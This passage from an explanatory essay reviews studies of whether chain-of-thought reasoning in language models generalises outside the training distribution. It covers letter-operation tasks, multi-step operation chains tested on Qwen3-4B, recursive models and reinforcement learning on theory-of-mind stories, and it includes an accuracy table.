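Researchers avoid this problem by training language models on artificial tasks, so they know exactly what the models have seen. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, used short strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, which turns CATS into PNGF. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns CATS into ATSC. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate result.

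When the test used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the models got every answer right. When they had trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, they got 0.01 per cent right. They got none right when the test included an operation they had never seen. On the fourth pair, their intermediate result was always right, but their final answer was almost always wrong. Models trained on one order of the two different operations and tested on the other gave the right final answer after a wrong intermediate result, because the order doesn't affect the final answer.

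Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. But their design makes failure unusually likely because it has only two operations. If the missing pair is two moves of the first letter, every training example that starts with that operation continues with the alphabet shift, so a model can ignore the second instruction without making a mistake in training. The models quickly learned the missing kind when examples of it were added, amounting to about 0.015 per cent of the data. The image networks that Uselis and colleagues trained also failed on new combinations when they had seen little variety.

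In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) obtained a very different result with five operations, such as reversing a sequence of symbols or removing duplicates. They trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on short chains of operations and tested it on longer ones. In one version, the model wrote down the current sequence and the remaining operations after each step, and in the other it gave only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

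| Length of training chains | 3 steps, written out | 9 steps, written out | 3 steps, answer only | 9 steps, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8 | 22.3 | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 79.3 | 75.9 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 | 100.0 | 90.4 | 51.0 | 5.7 |

Writing out the steps makes the fourth premise true at a smaller scale. A chain of nine operations is new as a whole, but at each step the model does something it has practised, which is to take the first operation on the list, apply it and cross it off. Liang and colleagues prove that the error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the steps, where the constant does not depend on the number of steps. In another experiment, they left one operation out of all the longer training chains and showed it only in single steps. Accuracy on nine-step chains was still between 67 and 87 per cent, depending on the operation.

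The two studies also cast doubt on a common explanation of such results, the distance between the training and test distributions. Zhao and colleagues bound the test error by the training error plus a term that grows with this distance. The distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the two distributions have no problems in common. The bound is then higher than the largest possible loss, so it does not predict whether the model will fail. The model solved 90 per cent of nine-step chains, even though these are at the maximum distance from chains of three and five steps. Success seems to depend more on whether a new problem breaks down into familiar steps than on how far the test distribution as a whole is from the training distribution.

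Familiar steps do not guarantee a correct answer either. The model trained on three-step chains solved 99.3 per cent of new three-step problems, or about 99.8 per cent accuracy per step. At that rate it would solve 98 per cent of nine-step problems, but it solved 79 per cent. The steps therefore became less reliable in longer chains, perhaps because the longer text around them was unfamiliar. In the experiments with one operation left out, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85 to 68 per cent when the model no longer wrote out the full state after each step.

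Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, offer an explanation that fits both studies. A model given the whole text may learn to rely on clues outside the current subtask, and simplicity bias can favour these clues over the correct rule. The clues stop working when the surrounding text changes. A recursive model solves each subtask in a separate context, so it cannot use them. This restriction helps little on familiar problems. Both kinds of model can learn the correct rule, so the recursive model's advantage on new problems comes from having no access to text outside the subtask.

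These tasks all have steps that someone can list and check. On tasks with less clear steps, reinforcement learning can improve a model's scores without widening what it can do. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) used it to train small language models on stories that require keeping track of what each character knows. The models improved greatly on the kinds of story they had practised. On a different set of stories, they scored between 56.9 and 61.8 per cent, depending on the training data, while the untrained model scored 59.2. On another set, training on one kind of story lowered accuracy from 27 to 14.5 per cent. The training taught these small models the format of particular tests more than the skill those tests share, though larger models may do better.
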